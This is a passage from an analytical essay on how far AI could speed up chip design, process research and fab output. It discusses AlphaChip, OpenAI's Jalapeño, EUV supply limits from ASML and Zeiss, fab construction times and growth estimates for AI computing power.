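If a developer lost much of its computing power, for instance through export controls, that would be a natural experiment for testing the software view. Researchers could track how much compute the developer needed to reach a given level of ability. If that amount kept falling at the old rate, its software research was limited by ideas, whereas if it stopped falling, the limit was chips. Longer gaps between the developer's models would not be enough to refute the software view, because the same training run takes twice as long on half the chips even if research continues as before.

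Cunningham and colleagues also propose a survey that companies could run almost immediately. It would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would bring nearly as much progress as doubling both, software could improve a long way without new factories. If it would bring almost none unless computing power also doubled, a software explosion would soon be limited by the supply of chips.

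## How much AI can add to chip research

If a shortage of chips limits software research, AI could help by making each chip better. It could do circuit design almost entirely in simulation, but research on manufacturing processes and equipment also needs physical trials.

AI has advanced quickly in circuit design, especially in 2026, but the best-documented result in process research is more modest. This difference matters for the chip research loop because the high estimates of r, the returns to research, come mainly from decades of improvements to processes and machines.

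### AlphaChip and the dispute over its layouts

Google's AlphaChip does one step of circuit design. It positions a processor's large blocks, such as memory arrays, before other software fits everything else around them. Poor positions make the wires longer, which slows the chip and wastes power. AlphaChip places one block at a time on an empty grid and receives a score for the finished layout. Over many attempts, it learns which placements score well. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip practises on blocks from earlier chips and then produces in hours a layout that would take people weeks or months.

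Google's engineers still designed the processors and the blocks. They used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one version of Google's AI processor, the TPU v5e, and 25 in a later one, Trillium. The Decoder reports that the wires in these layouts were 3.2 percent shorter than in human experts' layouts for the v5e, and 6.2 percent shorter for Trillium. A 6 percent reduction in wire length in some blocks is a small part of what makes one generation of processors better than the last.

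Researchers outside Google dispute even this kind of gain. Google's 2021 paper in Nature reported layouts as good as or better than those of human designers in every important respect. Markov (2023) concluded from two later evaluations, in *The False Dawn*, that the method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer of the harmful ones as it runs.

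AlphaChip's creators replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that one of the evaluations had skipped the practice stage, used too little computing power and tested designs for old manufacturing processes. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues later extended *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) to answer these objections. They used the trained model that Google had released, ran the training for twice the recommended number of rounds and added designs for a 7-nanometer process. They then measured the power, performance and area of the results with a commercial design tool. Human designers and simulated annealing still did better, and used much less computing power.

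Nature also investigated the original paper. Google said that the inquiry "found entirely in our favor", and Markov replied that nobody can reproduce the results without Google's private data (Data Center Dynamics, *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*).

Both sides could be right about their own tests. Google trained its system on its own processor designs, which outsiders can't obtain, and the system may work better on those than on public designs. Google's repeated use of the layouts is good evidence that they are fit for production, but weaker evidence that AI was needed to find them, because a well-tuned older method might have done as well.

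### Jalapeño, designed in nine months

OpenAI's Jalapeño involved AI in much more of the design. The chip runs finished models and isn't designed to train new ones. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. OpenAI designed the architecture, and the American chip company Broadcom turned it into a design that a factory could make. TSMC manufactures the chip on a 3-nanometer process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

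The nine months began with the first circuit code. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) dates the concept to late 2024 and the tape-out to late 2025. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from when the first team members were hired, and Lorica (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip*, mentions a count of 19. All of these are fast compared with the two to three years that Sequoia Capital, an investor in the chip design start-up Ricursive, says is usual.

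OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI explored different ways to build the circuits, shortened the cycle of measuring and checking them, and improved the arithmetic circuits. ServeTheHome's report of a conference talk gives two measured gains over a human baseline. AI made a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers 56 percent better, though the report doesn't specify whether this was in power, performance or area. It also made the matrix unit, which does most of a model's arithmetic, 10 percent smaller. If matrix units filled a third of the chip, that would free about 3 percent of the chip's area.

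How much time AI saved is less clear. Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that OpenAI's models found about 20 improvements that people would have needed another month to find, and that human experts already expected many of them. OpenAI's president was therefore describing a saving of weeks. OpenAI credits the nine months only partly to AI, and also to Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between OpenAI's hardware and software engineers. Shan and colleagues add a large budget, practical design choices and a very strong team. Comparing the nine months with the usual two to three years would greatly exaggerate what AI contributed.

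On three openly available models, the finished chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as the Nvidia systems OpenAI compared it with. OpenAI supplied these figures, though Shan and colleagues watched the tests in its laboratory. The observers consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory and is already reaching customers.

The gain also depends on whether a developer is short of electricity or processors. By OpenAI's figures, Jalapeño produces 1.7 times as much output per watt as Nvidia's GB300 when running the model DeepSeek R1. But a Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and a GB300 at 1,400, so each Jalapeño produces about 17 percent less than each GB300. The new chip would help a developer short of electricity a lot, but one that could get only a fixed number of processors would gain nothing on this task. The comparison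 could look different per wafer, because the two products contain different amounts of silicon.

AI may have helped more after the chip came back from the factory. OpenAI reports that AI-written programs for selected parts of a model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as versions written by human experts. These gains are part of the software loop, since they need no new chips.

### Redwood and other small designs

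Architect Labs, a Californian start-up, gave AI much more responsibility, but for a far smaller chip. According to *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a high-level specification for an AI processor for robots and drones. The company's AI system then produced the circuit code, tests, mathematical proofs of correctness and software in under two weeks, with no human help below the level of the specification. The tests covered 95 percent of each block. Architect Labs says the system can redo and recheck the hardware within 48 hours of a change to the specification, not counting tests of the complete chip, which take as long as the commercial checking software takes to run.

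Nobody has manufactured Redwood. It runs language models with billions of parameters, but only on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like another circuit. From the FPGA, the company projects that a version made on an 8-nanometer Samsung process would do 1.75 times as much work as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano with about 47 percent less power. *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) points out that this compares projections for Redwood with measurements of a real product. Nvidia plans to release a successor to the Orin Nano in the first half of 2027, so Redwood may have to compete with a better product by the time a factory could make it.

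The two weeks therefore cover the work up to a checked circuit. A company would still have to prepare a layout for a particular factory, have the chip made and test it. A working chip would be much stronger evidence, since problems with heat, timing and power supply can go unnoticed until the chip is made.

Redwood is the most ambitious of several recent designs by very small teams. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person directed a group of AI agents on evenings and weekends, and after five weeks sent a small neural network chip to a factory run shared by many designs. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes an AI system that read a research paper on data compression and designed an AI processor around it. The survey also notes that AI agents working without much structure can write worse circuit code than a model given one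 careful prompt. It finds few tests on AI processors, and almost none on the memory systems and arithmetic units of the large chips that train and run leading models.

These designs make it likely that AI will soon let small teams produce chips that once needed dozens of engineers. There would then be more specialised chips, and trying an unusual idea would cost less. These designs don't show whether AI can design a better data center processor than Nvidia's best engineers can, and Jalapeño is still the closest thing to a test of that.

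### What instant design would save

Even perfect design would shorten only part of the cycle from design to use. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip reached tape-out in late 2025, and the company plans to begin using it by the end of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that only a limited number of systems will be in place in 2026, with more in 2027. Design took nine months, so if the stage after tape-out takes 12, the full cycle takes 21. An AI that designed the chip in an afternoon would cut this to about 12 months, making the cycle less than twice as fast.

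Overlapping the generations, as TSMC does, could save more time. OpenAI is well into a second generation of Jalapeño and has begun planning a third. If design were much faster, it could send a new chip to the factory every few months. But it would have to go ahead with each design before learning how the previous one behaved in use, and a factory has to make a new set of master patterns for every design.

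Design gains may also run out sooner than gains from better transistors. Some come from specialisation, which designers can repeat only a limited number of times. Others come from using numbers with fewer bits. Jalapeño's highest rated speed is for 4-bit arithmetic, and a designer who has gone from 16 bits to 4 can halve the number of bits only twice more. For chips to keep improving for decades, AI would also have to help improve transistors.

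### A game played at Lam Research

Lam Research, an American company, builds machines that deposit films on wafers and etch patterns into them. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues turned the search for an etching recipe into a game between the company's engineers and computer algorithms.

The players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide using plasma, an electrically charged gas. For each recipe, they chose 11 machine settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows, and a simulator returned six measurements of the hole. Each recipe cost a virtual $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for the machine. The player who met all the targets at the lowest cost won. A random recipe had about a 3 in 100,000 chance of meeting them.

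Three senior and three junior engineers took part, all with doctorates. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000. The researchers then ran three algorithms 100 times each. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next recipe. Only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the best engineer's. The researchers continued one of the failed attempts, which met the target at a cost of $739,000.

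The best results came when the expert started the work and an algorithm finished it. With the right algorithm and handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000, about half what the expert needed alone. The expert also told the algorithm which range of settings to search. An algorithm that took over too early had too little data and usually cost more than the expert alone, while a late handover meant the expert had already spent too much on fine adjustments.

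The engineers knew from experience roughly how each setting would affect the hole, so they quickly got close to the right settings. They then struggled to get all six measurements right together, partly because they nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time. The algorithms changed many settings at once and were better at this last stage.

Halving the cost doesn't necessarily halve the time. The engineers tested an average of four recipes per batch, at $5,000 a batch, so $105,000 would pay for about 21 batches. The algorithm tested one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each. If the algorithm spent half of the $52,000, it would run 13 batches, and the engineer would run about five with the rest. That makes 18 batches instead of 21, which saves very little time if each batch takes equally long. An algorithm that chose several recipes at once could save more time, at some extra cost.

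AI could probably do more now than it did in the experiment. The algorithms started with no knowledge of chemistry and could not use the pictures of the hole that the engineers saw. A current language model has learned from a large scientific literature, so it might take over some of the expert's early work. Kanarik and colleagues suggested giving algorithms this kind of knowledge, but they still expected any player to need new measurements close to the target, where the settings interact in complicated ways. Real experiments are also harder to interpret because wafers and machines differ, and the simulator left out those differences.

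Better prediction could reduce the number of trials further. *EPreNet*, a 2026 paper, presents a neural network that quickly predicts the shape an etching process will leave. It cites earlier work in which a network predicted one kind of etching error to within 15 percent on average. That is accurate enough to discard many bad recipes before anyone uses a wafer, but a process with tolerances of a few atoms would still need final physical tests.

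Etching a hole is also only one of hundreds of steps in making a chip. Engineers have to make all the steps work together, and a change to one can spoil another. Equipment research is even slower, because engineers have to build a new machine before it can print its first test wafer. AI that halved the number of trials at every step would be very valuable to Lam and TSMC, but it would at most double the speed of the work that waits for those trials.

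### Where the estimate of r comes from

Past chip research was very productive. The usual estimate of its productivity comes from the 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth of research on chips with the growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures chip research by dividing the total research spending of chipmakers and equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 percent a year. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 35 percent growth a year.

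Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5. Counting doublings gives the same answer. Over 43 years, transistor numbers doubled about 21.5 times while research rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of research brought about five doublings of transistors. Strictly, r depends on total research to date rather than annual research, but the two grow at the same rate when research grows steadily.

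Bloom and his co-authors emphasised that the industry needed 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up the same pace. Each doubling of transistor numbers took about 15 percent more research than the one before. That is a very small increase for a chip research loop run by AI, because each doubling of computing power could double the number of AI researchers.

### Why r could be much lower for AI

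Davidson and colleagues use this value of 5 for hardware research in their model of explosive growth. AI supplies only the thinking, but the measurement also includes spending on laboratories, test wafers and prototype machines. Bloom and his co-authors counted a dollar spent on a machine the same as a dollar spent on an engineer.

If thought accounts for half of research costs and extra thought can smoothly replace equipment, doubling the amount of thought raises total research by about 41 percent, which is half a doubling on a log scale. The r that matters for AI is then 2.5 instead of 5. In general, this r equals the overall r multiplied by thought's share of research costs.

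| Overall r | Thought is 80% of costs | Thought is 50% of costs | Thought is 20% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The loop accelerates by itself only if the figure is above 1. With an overall r of 5, thought would have to make up more than a fifth of costs for that to happen, and with an r of 2.5, more than two fifths.

The table's estimates are generous to AI because thought often can't smoothly replace test wafers. As in the weak-link example, unlimited free thought might raise research output by only 35 percent if the laboratories stayed the same. But AI can make each experiment more informative, as it did in Lam's game, and a growing chip industry can pay for more experiments.

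Bloom and his co-authors also measured the number of transistors on a chip, which grew mainly because manufacturing processes and machines improved. AI has so far done best at circuit design, for which there is no comparable estimate of r. Forecasters who apply a value of 5 to AI chip designers are therefore using a return that mainly reflects improvements in manufacturing, not design.

Research may not account for all past progress either. The industry sold far more chips in 2014 than in 1971, and its engineers learned a lot by making them. Universities and suppliers outside the sample also contributed. If manufacturing experience and outside research produced part of the gains, doubling the industry's own research would bring fewer than five doublings.

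Recent progress in transistors has been much slower. TSMC says its 2-nanometer process fits at least 15 percent more transistors into the same area than N3E, which went into volume production about two years earlier. At that pace, transistor density would take ten years to double. If research still grew by 6.8 percent a year, r for density was only about 1 over this step. TSMC also says the new process uses 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed, and by that measure r was between 2 and 3. One step is a small sample, but it suggests that an r of 5 is now too high for process research and that the lower rows of the table are more realistic.

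### How much room physics leaves

The physicist Rolf Landauer discovered that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat, which sets the minimum energy use of ordinary computing. Real chips use far more, because a single arithmetic operation involves many bits, wires resist the current, and transistors leak and need a safety margin to switch reliably.

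*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), by Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, estimates how efficient chips could become with today's kind of transistor. Its central estimate is about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. ServeTheHome lists Jalapeño's peak speed as 13.4 × 10^15 four-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or about 1.9 × 10^13 per joule. On these figures, the best possible chip with this kind of transistor would be about 250 times as efficient as Jalapeño, a gain of about eight doublings.

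An accelerating loop could use up eight doublings quickly. The industry would need only about three times all the chip research done so far if r stayed at 5, but about 250 times if r were 1. Either way, energy efficiency would stop improving at the limit, long before reaching the millionfold gain that Forethought estimates from chip technology. The remaining factor of about 4,000 would have to come from making each chip more cheaply or from a different kind of device. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle get below Landauer's minimum, but nobody has built a competitive processor that way.

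A 250-fold gain in efficiency would still be very large. It would take 16 years if efficiency doubled every two years. Even if AI made chip research twice as fast, so that efficiency doubled every year, the improvement would be gradual and take eight years.

### A test of whether the loop is closing

Small versions of the loop already exist. OpenAI has run one of its coding models on samples of Jalapeño, a chip that earlier models helped design. Architect Labs reports that a language model running on Redwood helped design the next Redwood. Neither company has shown that using the new hardware improved or sped up the next design compared with using existing chips.

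OpenAI could test this with the second and third generations of Jalapeño by giving two equally skilled teams the same specification, budget and manufacturing process, and letting only one team use AI. If the team with AI produced a chip that did much more work per dollar, and the gap widened from one generation to the next as the AI ran on more and better chips, then advances in chip design would be helping to produce further advances. The test would have to compare manufactured chips and measure the time from the specification until enough of them were running to add noticeably to OpenAI's computing power.

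## How fast chip output can grow

A better chip design adds little to the world's computing power until factories can make the chip in large numbers. How soon they can do so depends on delays and production rates. The months a wafer spends in a fab delay the first chips but don't reduce monthly output after that. The rate at which ASML can build EUV machines limits how fast output can grow. AI could shorten several of the delays fairly soon, but raising the rates usually takes more buildings, machines and trained workers.

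### Building a fab

Exyte, which designs and builds fabs, has compared how long fab projects take in different regions. Tom's Hardware reports its figures in *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. According to Semiconductor Digest, they measure the time from the start of permitting and design to the first wafers.

| Region | Months before construction starts | Months of construction | Total |
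|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |

Taiwan issues permits quickly, and its builders work around the clock and are experienced enough to need less detailed drawings. Matching Taiwan's practice would save 19 months on an American fab without any AI. An AI that made design and paperwork instant would save at most 14 months, and only if officials approved the plans at once.

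AI could also help during construction. Exyte recommends making a digital model of the whole plant so that engineers can find mistakes before construction starts. Mistakes are easy to make because a large fab may hold 2,000 production machines, each with about 50 pipes, cables and other connections. But building one still takes 30 to 40 million hours of work and 83,000 tons of steel, and the concrete needs about a month to reach full strength.

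The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, studied 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. TrendForce reports that they took an average of 682 days from groundbreaking to production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*, American fabs of the 2010s took 918 days and Taiwanese ones 642. Planning software improved enormously over those three decades, yet Taiwan's fabs of the 2010s took only 12 days less than its long-run average. Fabs also became larger and more complicated, which probably offset much of the gain from better software.

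Much of the new capacity is going to places where fabs take longer to build, including the United States, which the OECD lists first among the economies with the largest planned increases. The average fab could therefore take longer to build even if builders everywhere got faster.

A chipmaker can avoid some of the wait by putting up a fab's building before it needs the space. The building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of the more than $20 billion that a leading-edge fab costs, and most of the rest goes on machines. As demand grows, the company can fill the building in stages and has to wait only for the machines.

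### EUV machines and their suppliers

ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 in 2026. The company plans to raise this by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 machines a year, and is looking into another 30 percent in 2028, to about 110. The 65 machines are over 50 percent more than ASML shipped in 2025, but Christophe Fouquet, its chief executive, said in an October interview that even the planned increases would not meet demand (*ASML Holding NV*, 2026). Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

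ASML can reach 110 machines in its existing buildings, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). It does this partly by building each machine faster. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reports that ASML is cutting build time from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. If a machine occupies the same floor space throughout the build, that space can then produce about 40 percent more machines a year.

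Some of the saving comes from changes to ASML's testing, as van Gerven (2026) notes in *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*. AI might well find more such savings, because working out which tests are unnecessary mostly means analysing past results.

Newer machines also print wafers faster. ASML's current model prints 230 wafers an hour, and one due in 2027 prints 260. MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) mentions a stronger light source that should allow about 330 by 2031. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, estimated that the machines sold in 2027 would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than those sold in 2026, with only 30 percent more machines.

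The parts are harder to speed up. ASML buys all its mirrors and lenses from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, which can build the complete optical systems at only two sites. ASML says in its annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines it can produce. Zeiss spends months shaping a mirror. For the newest "high-NA" machines, which print finer patterns, it measures the surface several times to within a fraction of a nanometer, using a 150-ton instrument in a vacuum chamber.

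Money has not removed this limit. By the end of 2025, ASML had €1.91 billion in outstanding loans to Zeiss and had paid it another €1.19 billion in advance for optics. Zeiss broke ground on its latest expansion in 2022 and moved into the first building in July 2026. At that pace, another building approved today would produce no extra mirrors until about 2030. ASML started building a second large campus in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

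Zeiss has delayed EUV production twice, when chipmakers first adopted the machines and again during the pandemic. It now says it can meet rising demand and expand further if necessary. This claim is believable for the increases ASML has planned, since the new space is already opening. It is much weaker evidence that Zeiss could double or triple its output within a few years.

ASML depends just as heavily on TRUMPF, another German company, for the lasers that help generate the extreme ultraviolet light (TRUMPF 2025). TRUMPF planned to start series production of a new model in 2026. The new laser weighs over 20 tons and has more than 450,000 parts, according to Defense and Munitions' *ASML honors TRUMPF for new EUV laser*. AI could help TRUMPF design a simpler laser, but dozens of smaller suppliers would still have to make the parts.

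### From a delivered machine to working chips

An engineer who develops AI systems at a Samsung fab in the United States estimated on LessWrong that assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including setup in the fab. This implies that a machine needs about three or four months of setup after it arrives before it can start printing. AI could plan this work and diagnose faults, but technicians would still have to connect, align and test the 180-ton machine.

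Once the fab is running, a wafer takes months to pass through it. Very little of that time is exposure to light. An EUV machine that processes 230 wafers an hour spends about 16 seconds on each, so even 100 layers would take less than half an hour. The wafer spends the rest of the time in other steps or waiting for a free machine. AI could shorten the waits with better schedules, which would deliver the first chips sooner, but in a full fab the slowest group of machines would still limit monthly output.

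If a fab raised its yield, the share of its chips that work, from 70 percent to 100 percent, it would produce 43 percent more working chips from the same machines. It couldn't repeat that gain, because yield can't go above 100 percent.

The Samsung engineer wrote that leading-edge fabs have usually needed one to two years of trial production to raise the yield. Some defects appear only once the fab is processing a thousand wafers a day. AI could search the production records for the cause of a defect in minutes, if the fab's sensors had picked it up. But if a wafer takes three months to process, four rounds of fixes take a year, even with instant diagnosis. Engineers can save time by trying several fixes at once or running only part of the process.

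This delay affects efforts to introduce new processes more than efforts to increase output from existing ones. A fab that copies a proven process starts with most of the problems solved, so chipmakers can expand production of an existing chip faster than they can introduce a better one.

### Memory and packaging

Memory was in short supply in 2026, and memory makers are expanding faster than processor makers. ASML expects its sales of machines for memory to rise by over 75 percent in 2026, compared with over 25 percent for advanced processors. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, forecasts that spending on equipment for memory fabs will pass $50 billion in 2026 and approach $80 billion by 2029 (Read, *SEMI Projects 300mm Memory Equipment Investment to Surpass $50 Billion in 2026*). Memory makers also need EUV machines for their newest chips, so they are competing with TSMC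 for the same 65.

SK Hynix's M15X fab in South Korea took more than three years to reach commercial production, but its output was then due to rise more than fivefold in less than a year. Blackridge Research's *Top 10 Largest Semiconductor Fabs in the World 2026* dates the start of construction to October 2022 and commercial production to February 2026, four months earlier than planned. Output was due to rise from about 10,000 wafers a month to at least 55,000 by the end of 2026. The expansion could be planned on a shorter schedule because the fab already had a building and a working process.

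Packaging should be easier to expand because the wiring that joins finished chips is much coarser than the wiring inside them. Packaging plants can therefore use older lithography machines, though they still need specialised equipment and materials. Read reports in *Global Semiconductor Equipment Sales Forecast to Reach a Record $229 Billion* that SEMI expects record equipment sales of $229 billion in 2028, partly because of packaging and testing.

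### A fab engineer's estimate of what AI would add

The Samsung engineer asked what would happen to chip output if AI could suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The AI would take over yield analysis, factory design, construction planning and the training of technicians. The engineer concluded that manufacturing capacity would grow 20 to 30 percent faster, and that even capable humanoid robots would make little difference to this figure.

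In June 2025, SEMI forecast that capacity for advanced chips (those made on 7-nanometer and newer processes) would grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, or about 14 percent a year. Starting from this forecast, the engineer expected growth of 16.8 to 18.2 percent a year with AI.

Over ten years, growth of 14 percent a year multiplies output 3.7-fold, growth of 16.8 percent multiplies it 4.7-fold, and growth of 18.2 percent multiplies it 5.3-fold. With AI, output would reach the level otherwise expected in ten years about a year and a half to two years sooner.

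The engineer has worked on AI in fabs for more than three years but called the figure ultimately a guess. It mainly covers the next two to three years. Extending it to ten years assumes that AI never finds a much better way to make mirrors or bring up a new process, which becomes harder to believe the longer very capable AI has been at work. The figure is most convincing for the first few years, when chipmakers can use only the machines that suppliers already know how to build.

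The 14 percent is also out of date. *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* (Han 2026) reports estimates that world chip sales will pass $1 trillion in 2026, four years sooner than expected. Higher prices explain part of that, but orders for machines have risen too. If ASML carries out its plans, it will deliver 65 + 85 + 110 = 260 standard EUV machines from 2026 to 2028. If chipmakers had 300 in use at the end of 2025, they would have 560 three years later, an increase of 23 percent a year. The increase would be 27 percent a year if they started with 250 machines, and 20 percent if they started with 350.

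Ordinary demand may therefore make the number of EUV machines grow faster than the engineer expected advanced capacity to grow with help from AI. Wafer output may not keep up with the number of machines, because chipmakers are using EUV for more layers on each wafer and many machines are going to memory production. However, newer machines are faster, which increases wafer output.

The estimate may be more useful as a measure of how much AI adds to the growth that demand would produce anyway. If capacity would otherwise grow by 23 percent a year, raising that rate by 20 to 30 percent gives growth of 28 to 30 percent a year. Over ten years, output would then rise 11- to 14-fold instead of 8-fold.

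### Why AI computing power has grown so much faster

The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, while advanced wafer capacity grows roughly 14 to 25 percent a year. AI companies have closed the gap by buying a rising share of the wafers and getting more computing power from each one. Their growing budgets let them outbid the makers of phones and personal computers. Prices are rising for ordinary computer memory as well as the kind used with AI processors, which suggests that other buyers are already affected.

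If advanced wafer output grows by 14 percent a year and the computing power from each wafer doubles every two years (41 percent a year), total computing power grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. For AI's computing power to grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, AI's share of the wafers then has to double every year. The table gives rough estimates of how long this can last before AI uses every advanced wafer, for several possible starting shares.

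| AI's share of advanced wafers at the start | Years until it reaches 100% if wafer output grows 14% a year | Years if wafer output grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 1.5 |

In practice the limit would come sooner, because people will keep buying phones and laptops, and data centers also need ordinary processors. If AI could get only half of the wafers, each time in the table would be about a year shorter. Better chips could postpone the limit. If computing power per wafer doubled every year, AI could start from a 10 percent share and keep up the present pace for about six years. That pace would be hard to sustain once designers can't reduce the number of bits further.

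The first source of growth will therefore probably run out within about five years. Under the assumptions behind the 14 percent column, AI computing power would then grow 1.6-fold a year, doubling every 17 months instead of every seven as it does now. Erdil's case for long timescales depends on a similar rate, a doubling about every 16 months for 20 years. Cunningham and colleagues add that limits on electricity, capital or economic growth could also slow the expansion.

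Over a decade, growth of 3.3-fold a year would multiply AI computing power about 150,000 times. The slower rates would multiply it about 1,200 times, with a factor of 3.7 from more wafers, 32 from better chips and 10 from a rise in AI's share from 10 to 100 percent. Using the Samsung engineer's highest figure for wafer growth raises the total only to about 1,700.

Slower growth in chip output would not stop AI progress. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would still grow nearly fivefold a year, about half as fast as it has been growing. Effective compute would grow more slowly if software research turned out to need more chips for experiments.

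### Reasons to expect faster growth

Industry has sometimes grown much faster than chipmaking does now. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled every year on average. Shipyards took about 230 days to build the first Liberty ships, a standard cargo design, but typically about six weeks by 1943.

If governments treated chips as urgently as wartime production, they could pay for factories in advance, approve permits at once and put builders on night shifts. Getting enough chipmaking machines would be harder. In World War II, car companies made aircraft and engines largely with workers and tools they already had, but no other industry has spare factories that could make EUV mirrors. The Liberty ships are still a reason not to treat today's build times as fixed, because shipbuilders got faster mainly by building the same ship thousands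 of times and dividing the work into simpler parts.

In a more recent example, Chinese companies built 14 fabs in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 95 in the 2010s. Most were for less advanced chips, though, and building more fabs couldn't solve the shortage of leading-edge machines.

Chipmakers prefer to expand slowly because a new fab can lose billions if it opens just as demand falls, and this caution may also hold back output. Elon Musk complained about it when announcing Terafab, a plan for a very large new fab that Intel has since joined. Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* points out that such a project could make ASML the bottleneck. By July 2026, customers had ordered nearly all the standard EUV machines ASML planned to make in 2027, so in its early years Terafab would mostly take machines that other fabs wanted.

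ASML's record is better evidence that long-term orders can speed up production. In April it planned for at least 60 machines in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and by July it had raised these figures to 65 and 85. If it kept increasing deliveries by 30 percent a year until 2035, it would ship about 690 machines that year, and chipmakers would have about ten times as many as the 300 assumed for the end of 2025. ASML, Zeiss and TRUMPF would each have to keep opening new factories, but they would have several years to prepare.

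Increasing the output of machines already in use is quicker than building new ones. ASML sells upgrades that raise the number of wafers a machine can print per hour, and a 10 percent gain on 300 machines would add as much capacity as 30 new ones, almost half a year's deliveries. AI that helped design such upgrades could have an effect within months of being deployed. However, the upgrades would increase the output of finished chips only in fabs where lithography is the slowest step.

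Chipmakers can also print fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, though each additional exposure adds steps and can introduce defects. Memory makers are switching to EUV because a single EUV exposure costs less than several older ones, but they could go back if EUV machines stayed scarce. ASML makes about 130 of the most advanced older machines a year and plans to increase that number by 30 percent in 2027 as well.

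A completely different kind of lithography could in principle remove the dependence on ASML, but the history of high-NA machines suggests that developing it would be slow. Those machines are a modification of existing EUV technology, yet ASML started work on them more than ten years ago, and Samsung plans to use them in volume production only from 2028 and TSMC from around 2030. AI could shorten the design work, but a new method would also need its own light sources, chemicals and suppliers, as well as years of work to improve yields.

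### Orders and construction starts

Because fabs and machines take so long to build, an acceleration in chip output would show up in orders years before it affected AI. SEMI's latest forecast, from October 2026, describes a strong boom. Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) gives its main figures, which cover fabs that use 300-millimeter wafers:

- 20 new fabs or production lines start construction in 2026 and 18 in 2027.
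- 13 begin operating in 2026 and 23 in 2027.
- Construction spending rises by 33 percent in 2027, to $63.3 billion, and by 8 percent in 2028.
- Equipment spending rises from $149 billion in 2026 to $227 billion in 2029, or 15 percent a year.

None of these figures points to growth that keeps speeding up. The number of fabs opening in 2027 jumps because companies started building them years earlier, but construction starts are roughly level. SEMI counts nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction for 2026 to 2030 and expects another 50 for 2030 to 2035, though the later figure is less informative because few companies have settled their plans that far ahead.

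Announced schedules for new fabs can mislead. TSMC's first Arizona fab fell a year behind, and Intel delayed its Ohio fabs from 2025 to late 2026 or beyond. Orders for EUV machines are a better signal of future chip output because customers commit money to them and lose heavily if the machines sit unused for long.

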